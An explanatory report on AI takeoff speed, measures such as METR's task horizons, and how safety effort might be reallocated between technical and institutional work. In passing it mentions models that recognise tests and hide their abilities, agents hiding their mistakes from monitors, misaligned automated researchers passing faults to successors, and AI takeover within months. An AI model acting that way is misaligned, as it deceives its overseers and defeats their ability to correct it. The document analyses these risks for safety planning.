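# Indicators of AI takeoff speed and when they justify reallocating safety effort

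## What is takeoff speed, and what safety effort could be moved?

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) goes from about human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Nobody has seen such a transition. Guesses about its length run from days to decades, and some people expect no takeoff at all. Takeoff speed affects how best to divide the limited people, money and computing power available for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. For example, a law that takes six years to pass would be little help if the transition lasted six months.

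A timeline is the time left until AI reaches a named milestone, regardless of how fast it improves afterwards. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. If AI matches good human researchers in 2028 but needs another fifteen years to far surpass them, because each step requires new chip factories and slow experiments, the timeline is short but the takeoff is slow. A long timeline can also precede a fast takeoff, as it would if AI caught up only in 2050 and pulled far ahead within three months.

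Forecasters estimate timelines and takeoff speed separately. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one of the group's forecasters gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, arrives within a year of the first AI that can do all of a project's coding, and a 60 per cent chance that it arrives within three years. Neither figure is an estimate of when that coding AI will arrive. OpenAI drew the same distinction in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), with a two-by-two matrix of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. The company wrote that many of its staff thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest of the four combinations, partly because an early start would leave less of a compute overhang, meaning existing computing power that better software could suddenly put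 to much greater use.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, suspects that most of the disagreement about AI risk is now about takeoff speed. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Cotra observes that even people who worry little about extinction now often expect AGI within ten years or less, but doubt that much will follow quickly. Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions, since people with the very shortest timelines tend to use "AGI" for a less capable system, and takeoff looks longer when measured from an earlier point.

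### Rival yardsticks

The classic definition of takeoff speed, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the clock time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists Bostrom's three speeds. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. Neither end of the interval in his definition is sharp, and Cotra points out that it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without naming the feats it can perform.

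In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff speed in terms of economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff would involve very rapid growth. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas at 2 per cent output takes some 35 years to double. AI Impacts searched historical estimates of world output for earlier fast takeoffs, using the general form of the rule (a doubling in *n* years with no earlier doubling in 4*n* years). It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The estimates for those periods are sparse, but a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would have no precedent in the last five thousand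 years.

However, *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* shows that output is a flawed measure of takeoff speed, because AI can advance smoothly and still affect the economy suddenly. In an invented example, AI accounts for a thousandth of world output, and AI's output quadruples every year while everything else stands still. After four years, world output is up by only a quarter. Over the next two years it quadruples, and the first one-year doubling arrives with no four-year doubling before it. By Christiano's test, this takeoff is fast, although AI's growth rate never changed.

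Cotra's own proposal, from February 2026, is to count years of technological progress per calendar year. One year of progress is the average yearly progress over the last twenty years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year would then bring.

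On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, then takes months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. The slow view also expects AI to accelerate its own progress, but only through physical production (chips, factories, power plants), so the world becomes unrecognisable over years. People who expect no takeoff think automated science will make research modestly faster, or will merely keep progress from stalling. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar position, in which superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research, because ideas run out or because hardware, data and theory limit progress.

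These measures can give opposite results. If capability advances quickly inside a few laboratories while businesses adopt the results slowly, takeoff is fast by Bostrom's measure but has hardly started by Christiano's. The measures also start at different points. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily do 100 per cent, which is roughly where Bostrom's measure begins. Two people can therefore agree on every date and still disagree about whether takeoff is slow or fast, so the term "fast takeoff" is of very little use to a planner unless its start, end point and unit are specified.

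### How AI research could feed on itself

Developers produce a frontier AI model through a training run, in which a learning algorithm processes enormous quantities of text and other data on specialised chips and adjusts the model until it performs well. Training compute is the amount of processing this takes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) relies on an estimate that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Algorithms also improve, so a later model can get the same result with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a laboratory uses ten times as much compute on a training run, with methods that are three times as efficient, its effective compute rises thirtyfold.

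Researchers improve algorithms by coding an idea, testing it in a small training run, and using the result to decide what to try next. The AI Futures Project divides the inputs to this work into coding, computing power for experiments, and "research taste", which is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them.

Once AI takes over some of these steps, a better model speeds up the research that produces its successor, and so on. This cycle is called a software feedback loop when better software drives it without extra hardware. Any useful tool has a weak version of this effect. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of Google. If its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their hours on web searches and the company makes searching 10 per cent faster, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, which barely brings forward the next improvement.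 AI that can write the code and choose the experiments contributes far more. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its improvement. Whether the loop then speeds up or fades depends largely on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The AI Futures Project's simulations include takeoffs that last a few months and explosions that fizzle out until more computing power arrives.

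*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) proposes judging how far a company has automated its research by imagining that all the people were removed. AI has reached *adequacy* if research would still continue without them, however slowly. It has reached *parity* when losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people would, and *supremacy* when research would go faster without the people. In April 2026 Cotra thought AI companies had probably not reached even adequacy, but that this was not entirely obvious, since no company would hand over its research as soon as AI could barely manage it.

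OpenAI's account of its own research in September 2026, reported by Fortune (2026), fits somewhere on the lower part of that scale. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025, and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had taken over much of the troubleshooting. People still set the priorities and judged the results. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

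None of this settles how fast takeoff will be. Experts at a July 2025 workshop run by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reached no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau, even if companies keep using more AI in their research.

### Technical and sociotechnical safety work

Technical safety work is research and engineering on the models themselves. Alignment researchers train a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, and interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside it. Others build evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour. A current problem is designing tests that still work on a model that can recognise a test and hide what it can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes this problem among its priorities. It came out of a meeting in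 May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

Sociotechnical safety work deals with how AI systems, their users and institutions interact. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as drafting rules on who is liable when an AI system causes damage, finding out what support whistleblowers at AI companies need, and studying AI accidents in the setting where they happened. Sociotechnical work also includes preparing society for failures. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute, the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls for stronger critical infrastructure and for institutions that can respond to new threats.

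The case for this second kind of work rests partly on past disasters. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) begins with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the danger, but NASA launched anyway. Kroll and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the whole system of people, incentives and machinery, and that a model can pass every benchmark for alignment or robustness without making that system safe. They also reject the framing of risk "from AI" and from hypothetical future inventions, so they would not base decisions on takeoff speed. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson went nearly as far in their 2023 letter to *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?*, arguing that only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit the dangers of advanced AI.

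Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) takes a more moderate position. Technical analysis tests whether the code works and whether the system is reliable in the laboratory; sociotechnical analysis also examines what happens once people encounter the system. This version is more useful for dividing a budget. *Challenger* needed both a better seal and a better way of hearing bad news, but we can't infer from this how much to spend on each.

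Much safety work is both technical and sociotechnical. A court can assign liability for an AI system's actions only if someone has built the audit logs that show what the system did. Laboratory tests can measure how much a model would help an attacker, but they can't determine how much help is too much. Curtis and colleagues include interpretability and evaluation in their sociotechnical agenda, alongside law. Moving effort "from technical to sociotechnical" will therefore sometimes mean that the same people continue much the same project but ask a different question.

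### What can move

Researchers, engineers, lawyers and civil servants can change projects or employers, funders can redirect grants, and laboratories can redirect compute. Gan explains that customers, capability research (which makes models stronger) and safety research all compete for the same chips. Gan's numerical scenario assumes that a laboratory gives half its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and the rest to customers. Moving five percentage points from customers to safety would then double the compute for safety while reducing customers' compute by only about a ninth.

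Political attention can also move, though no single body controls it. It includes legislative time, agency priorities and space on summit agendas. The Singapore meeting made a small shift of this kind. Its earlier report grouped research under risk assessment, technical methods for building safe systems, and control after deployment. The 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

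AI labour is the newest kind of safety effort that could be moved. In 2023 OpenAI planned to use AI to help people evaluate the output of complex models, and later to come up with ideas for alignment. By July 2026 the leading developers were increasingly using AI to oversee other AI, including for safety evaluations, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute warns that human operators may struggle to check the AI overseers. AI labour could grow very quickly during a takeoff, but it needs chips, so a laboratory that wants to run a thousand more AI systems as safety researchers has to take the computing power from other uses.

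No one person or organization controls all five. A laboratory decides how to use its compute, a foundation decides where its grants go, and a parliament sets its own timetable.

### Gauges and triggers

Residents of a river town cannot observe tomorrow's flood, but a gauge thirty kilometres upstream shows the water rising hours before it reaches them. The gauge reading is an indicator, a measurable signal of something people cannot see directly. It is a leading indicator because it changes before the flood arrives. Insurance claims are a lagging indicator because they describe the flood accurately but only a month later. A trigger is a reading, chosen in advance, that starts a stated action. For example, the council might decide to close the bridge and evacuate the riverside school when the gauge reaches four metres. It chooses the number before there is a flood because, during one, it would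 be tempted to wait another hour while shopkeepers objected.

Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI is speeding up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of takeoff. World output would lag if AI laboratories advanced faster than the wider economy. They also propose that planners who had assumed a long timeline revise that assumption if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They do not tie more drastic action to these triggers.

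Hydrologists can use records of past floods to work out what four metres upstream means for the town, but nobody has records of past takeoffs. The same reading can therefore support opposite conclusions. A rising share of automated research might be the start of an acceleration, or it might be what is now needed to keep progress going at its old pace. Experts at CSET's workshop faced the same difficulty. They began from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data might not bring them to agree. Sarma and colleagues also caution that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, the biggest decisions may have to be made before the evidence is available.

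## Why would the best mix of safety work depend on takeoff speed?

The usual argument for fitting safety work to takeoff speed is that speed affects how much time people will have to correct mistakes. If takeoff is fast, effort should go to the first automated researchers and the few companies building them. If it is slow, more should go to how people use AI and to the institutions that govern it. The argument depends on several premises, and critics have disputed most of them.

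### The premises

Institutions learn mostly from harm that has already happened. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed. It led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Learning this way takes an accident, an inquiry, a new rule and someone to enforce it. If each round takes three years, a fifteen-year takeoff has room for five, but a six-month takeoff ends before the first inquiry is finished.

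Anything that can't wait for an accident must therefore be ready before takeoff starts. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, applies this to the control problem, the problem of keeping an AI system under human control once it is more capable than its makers. If researchers hadn't solved that problem before a fast takeoff, they would have very little time left to do so, although the paper acknowledges that such a fast takeoff may be impossible.

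A short takeoff might leave room for very little safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses Gan's model of takeoff and assumes that safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that makes every later level of capability less dangerous. Takeoff begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed it lasts 18 months, with 5 per cent of the laboratory's compute going to safety. If total compute stayed constant, safety research during takeoff would use only as much compute as the whole laboratory uses in 27 days. Over six years, the same share would equal more than three and a half months of the laboratory's compute. To do that much in 18 months, the laboratory would have to give safety 20 per cent of its compute. Compute isn't the only input, and by the end of a takeoff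 AIs doing the research might get far more out of each chip than at the start. But safety work needed to guide the first months would have to be done before those gains arrived.

The argument also depends on the earliest automated researchers having an outsized influence on later AI. Each generation would help to design and train the next, so an undetected fault in one could end up in its successors. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn against using a misaligned AI researcher to build better AI. In a slow takeoff, people have years to inspect each generation before the next one replaces it.

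Finally, a fast takeoff would concentrate power in very few places. Cotra points out that a six-month lead in AI could become a lead of centuries in weapons technology, which would probably let one country dominate all the others. The staff, security and internal rules of two or three companies would then matter more than how everybody else uses their products. In a slow takeoff, competitors have time to catch up, and thousands of hospitals, banks and ministries decide what to let AI do. Courts and inspectors can oversee those organisations, whereas training a model better will not by itself stop a hospital from using it carelessly.

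Evidence about takeoff speed supports moving effort only if the speed changes which extra piece of work does the most good. Suppose one more technical researcher reduces risk by 5 units in a fast takeoff and 2 in a slow one, while one more specialist in law and institutions reduces it by 1 unit in a fast takeoff and 4 in a slow one. If *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff, the two hires are equally good when 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 4(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 1/3. Above one third, the researcher is the better hire. But if the specialist reduced risk by 6 units in a fast takeoff, the specialist would be the better hire at any value of *p*, so forecasts of takeoff speed would not affect the choice. These numbers are invented, and most objections to the argument amount to disputes about what the real ones are.

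### Fast takeoff as a reason for politics

Many of the people who most expect a fast takeoff put politics ahead of technical research. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues, who had come to expect that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive in 2027, called for a pause or at least a substantial slowdown in frontier AI development. Their ideal was an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement between governments. Their reasons were partly technical, because they thought companies were not on track to align such a system.

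Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the United States' lead over China, so American companies probably can't slow down enough on their own. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

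Others have reached similar conclusions. In *The Problem* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues expect human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence. They expect human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and they look to an aggressive policy response to prevent this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also starts from the difficulty of alignment and recommends building the means to slow or halt development. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

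This is a strong objection, because alignment research takes time too. Suppose it needs eight more years and takeoff will be over in two. Extra hiring might cut the eight years to six, which is still too long, but an agreement that delayed the end of takeoff by six years would leave enough time. The value of technical work therefore need not keep rising with takeoff speed. It is highest when takeoff is too fast for people to learn from accidents but slow enough for the research to be finished. It falls once takeoff is so fast that no realistic amount of hiring could finish the research in time.

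However, a pause depends on the same governments that the original argument expects to be too slow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. Lifland himself estimates that milder measures would gain little time. A rule that kept significantly stronger new models out of AI research for their first 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of that research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, which Amodei has promised to try, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if the policy stayed in place throughout takeoff. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days, or slightly more.

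Extra time is also useful only if researchers use it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, safety research can continue while capability research stops, so a pause adds to the stock of safety knowledge. A pause also needs technical tools, such as ways to check that a rival has stopped. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for slowing AI, because the world lacks them.

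So a fast takeoff can raise the value of both political and technical work. Institutions that have to wait for an accident before they act become less valuable. Agreements, emergency powers and verification methods become more valuable if people finish them beforehand. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise recommends preparing now for the full range of developments that very rapid progress would bring, rather than relying on alignment alone.

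### How a slow takeoff could still end badly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a slow takeoff would not necessarily be safe. It observes that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they could not run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose both kinds of influence. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages has good reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, but would have less reason if most of its revenue came from companies that employed hardly anyone.

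These losses can reinforce one another. Firms that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and a weakened public is less able to restrain the firms. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of the systems they depend on, even if no AI attempts a coup. Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes would not be enough to prevent this, because the owners' combined choices could still disempower everyone else.

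*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs and people who can't afford basic necessities. Many actors contribute, and no single event decides the outcome. Society therefore has to manage much of the risk after capable AI is developed, through how it adopts AI and supports people who lose their income.

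This undermines the premise that visible harm leads to better rules. Wages could fall visibly for ten years without an effective response if the people losing out have also lost the bargaining power to force one. The advice for a slow takeoff still holds, but institutional work becomes more urgent, and a slow takeoff is no longer an excuse to spend less on safety overall. People could lose bargaining power in much the same way without any takeoff, if AI stayed near human level for decades while it kept getting cheaper.

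It is unclear how likely such a slide is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, points out that they all assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Strikes, elections and court rulings might interrupt it, and a slow takeoff leaves time for many of them. Gradual disempowerment requires those responses to fail repeatedly over years, whereas a fast takeoff could go wrong after a few bad decisions at one company. This is a fair reason to think a slow takeoff is less dangerous, but not a reason to neglect the institutions that would have to respond.

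### Fixes that nobody adopts

A safety technique protects people only if laboratories use it, and they may have reasons not to. Suppose a company builds a monitor that catches AI agents hiding their mistakes, and it raises an alarm two weeks before a product launch. Whether the company delays the launch depends on who has the authority to stop it and what they would lose by doing so.

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Lazar and Nelson noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. Later sociotechnical work has put more stress on combining technical and social approaches. According to Stanford's account of a workshop that Lazar helped to organise, his best hope was to integrate deep technical work with an equally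 sound understanding of incentives and power. At the same workshop, Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani suggested that outsiders need to see the whole development process to tell where the public should intervene. Curtis and colleagues found considerable overlap in the outcomes that rival groups want from AI, despite their past conflict.

The benefit of a safeguard is roughly how well it works multiplied by how widely laboratories use it. A safeguard that stops 80 per cent of some kind of failure but covers only 10 per cent of AI systems stops 8 per cent of those failures overall. Improving it until it stops 90 per cent raises the total to 9 per cent, while doubling its coverage raises the total to 16 per cent. But if nobody has a safeguard that works, wider adoption achieves nothing. Lazar and Nelson disagree with Lifland and colleagues partly about which of these factors is closer to zero.

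Safeguards need adopters at any speed, so a funder can't use this objection to decide which way to move money when takeoff looks faster. But takeoff speed does affect which kind of institutional work is useful. In a fast takeoff, only a few companies and perhaps one or two governments would have to adopt a safeguard in time. Useful work would include placing independent evaluators inside laboratories and giving them roughly the same access as employees, which both Amodei and Lifland support. In a slow takeoff, standards and liability rules would have to reach a very large number of businesses and public bodies.

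### Resilience at any speed

Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that people with a wide range of values can accept, and that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them fail, rather than start from takeoff speed. They reject fast-takeoff scenarios and expect AI's effects to spread over decades because organisations adapt slowly, but they want policies that would hold up even if they were wrong about this. In *AI as Normal Technology* they object to weighing policies by the probability of catastrophe. Nobody has a record of similar past events or a precise model to derive that probability from, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. The same objection applies to the *p* in the hiring example.

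They borrow a scheme from the scholars Marchant and Stevens, who compared four ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution try to prevent harm, but both suit AI badly because its dangers are hard to identify before people use it. Liability makes someone pay for harm afterwards, which is difficult when the cause is uncertain. The fourth approach, resilience, means acting in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

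Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and call three of them "no regret" policies, because they help however AI develops. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press; the second builds up research, transparency and technical expertise in government; and the third provides direct defences, such as early-warning systems and incident reporting. The fourth group includes promoting competition, releasing open models that anyone can download, and dividing authority among several regulators. These measures help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience should address diffuse harms as well as potential catastrophes.

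The opposite policy is nonproliferation, which limits how many actors have powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences or a ban on open models. It appeals to people who expect superintelligence because governments could watch a handful of developers. Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments could not enforce it and that it would create single points of failure. In the 2000s, worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and an economy that relied on two or three AI models would have a similar weakness. Nonproliferation would also leave safety research that needs deep access to models to the companies' own staff.

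Takeoff speed could therefore determine whether a policy on open models helps or harms. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work, because measures that guard against one danger make the other worse. The value of their three groups of no-regret measures depends much less on speed, and people who expect a fast takeoff accept many of the same measures.

In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor issued a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research soon leads to superintelligence. The statement, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists steps that both sides consider sensible in any future, including independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both sides also support alignment research and ways of controlling AI that would work even if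 alignment failed, and they agree that a secret burst of rapid self-improvement would be dangerous. But the *AI 2027* team gives alignment much more weight because it expects other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's earlier reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, traced the biggest disagreement to the group's own expectation that AI would enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years.

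In a September 2026 note, Narayanan still expected people to remain a bottleneck in AI research, and considered this essential for keeping control. But Narayanan also considered self-improvement that runs without people a more important and tractable target for regulation than training compute. On this point, a sceptic of fast takeoff agrees with those who fear it about what regulators should watch.

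Even with an agreed list of good measures, a funder with money for ten posts has to choose among them, and a no-regret measure can be worth three times as much in one future as in another. Sarma and colleagues suggest timing each measure by the most relevant evidence. For example, security measures should respond to what AI can do, while changes to workforce policy can wait until job losses appear. They also observe that planning for difficult scenarios often produces tools that work well in easier ones. This favours starting early on work that nobody could start once a fast takeoff was under way. Mowshowitz warns that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a takeoff in 2027 would allow, and also if it assumes that the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

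### Which work depends on the speed

The ratings below are judgements about work that begins before takeoff. The first five kinds are worth some effort at any speed, although a faster takeoff makes some of them more valuable. The case for the last four depends much more on takeoff speed.

| Kind of work | Worth doing at any speed? | Effect of a faster takeoff on its value | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
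| Audits, transparency and whistleblower protection at AI companies | Yes | Raises | Outsiders have less time to discover what is happening inside a few laboratories |
| Security against theft of models and training methods | Yes | Raises | A short lead is worth more, and a thief could undo a pause |
| Alignment and monitoring of automated researchers | Yes | Raises, up to a point | Early faults could reach later models, but a very fast takeoff may end before the research is finished |
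| Technical expertise in government | Yes | Unclear | Officials must judge evidence faster but have fewer chances to act on it |
| Resilience of infrastructure and public services | Yes | Unclear | Shocks come closer together, but people have less time to strengthen defences |
| Tools and agreements for a pause | Depends on speed | Raises | Extra time is most valuable when little is left; with no takeoff, a pause mainly delays benefits |
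| Liability rules and standards revised after accidents | Depends on speed | Lowers | They improve over several rounds of learning, which a fast takeoff cuts short |
| Protecting people's incomes and political influence as AI replaces labour | Depends on speed | Unclear | Gradual losses have less time to build up, but sudden ones leave less time to respond |
| Open models and competition between developers | Depends on speed | Lowers, and may make it harmful | They spread defences and power if AI is a normal technology, but could make superintelligence harder to contain |

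## What does the growing length of tasks AI can finish tell us?

If the best mix of safety work depends partly on takeoff speed, planners need something they can measure before a takeoff. The best-known candidate is the task horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. People often post METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The horizon's very quick growth is good evidence that AI is getting closer to automating research, but much weaker evidence about how fast AI would improve afterwards.

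### How METR measures a task horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose to measure task length because AI agents usually have the skills for each single step but have trouble stringing many steps together.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and getting a tool that tests share-trading strategies to run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

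Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a scoring program marked every run as a success or a failure. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each agent's results:

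*P*(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's 50 per cent horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, so the probability of success is one half. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)ᵝ.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours would then succeed 80 per cent of the time on 24-minute tasks and about 23 per cent of the time on eight-hour tasks. On the same curve, it would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of 35 seconds or less. METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort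 the result.

A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The agent itself usually needs less time. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

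### The record so far

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon of OpenAI's models rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new suite (interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 days on the old one. Much of the difference came from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent.

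METR's doubling time also depends on the starting year. It is 196 days for a trend starting in 2019 and 89 days for one starting in 2024. Using the older suite, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
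| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
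| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Forecasters often ask when the horizon will reach a working month, or 167 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes about 3.8 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, close to the pace since 2023, that would take about 490 days from February 2026, until June 2027. At 212 days, or seven months, it would take about 806 days, until spring 2028. Both dates are earlier than the central estimate of mid-2029 that Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025, though they added that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 could bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026.

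The starting point is as uncertain as the pace. At 129 days per doubling, the wait would be about 640 days if Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, but about 170 days if its horizon was 66 hours. Requiring 80 per cent reliability instead of 50 would add 2.3 doublings, or roughly another 300 days, if the 50 per cent horizon stays five times as long as the 80 per cent horizon.

Even specialists have underestimated this trend. In January 2026, Cotra's middle estimate was that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026) considered that much too low and expected more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

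### Why newer models are harder to measure

A test can distinguish between strong models only if they fail part of it. Cotra, who now works at METR, counted 19 software tasks in the suite that were estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. With so few hard tasks left, a few results can move the estimate a long way, so the upper end of its interval is more than five times the estimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

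Adding longer tasks takes a lot of labor because people have to do them first. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It typically collects about four attempts per task. At that rate, fifty tasks of forty hours each would take 8,000 hours of skilled work, more than three times the human effort in the original study. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a less labor-intensive method. It estimates a task's difficulty from the results of many AI models, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into human time. The conversion would be an extrapolation for tasks longer than any that people have timed.

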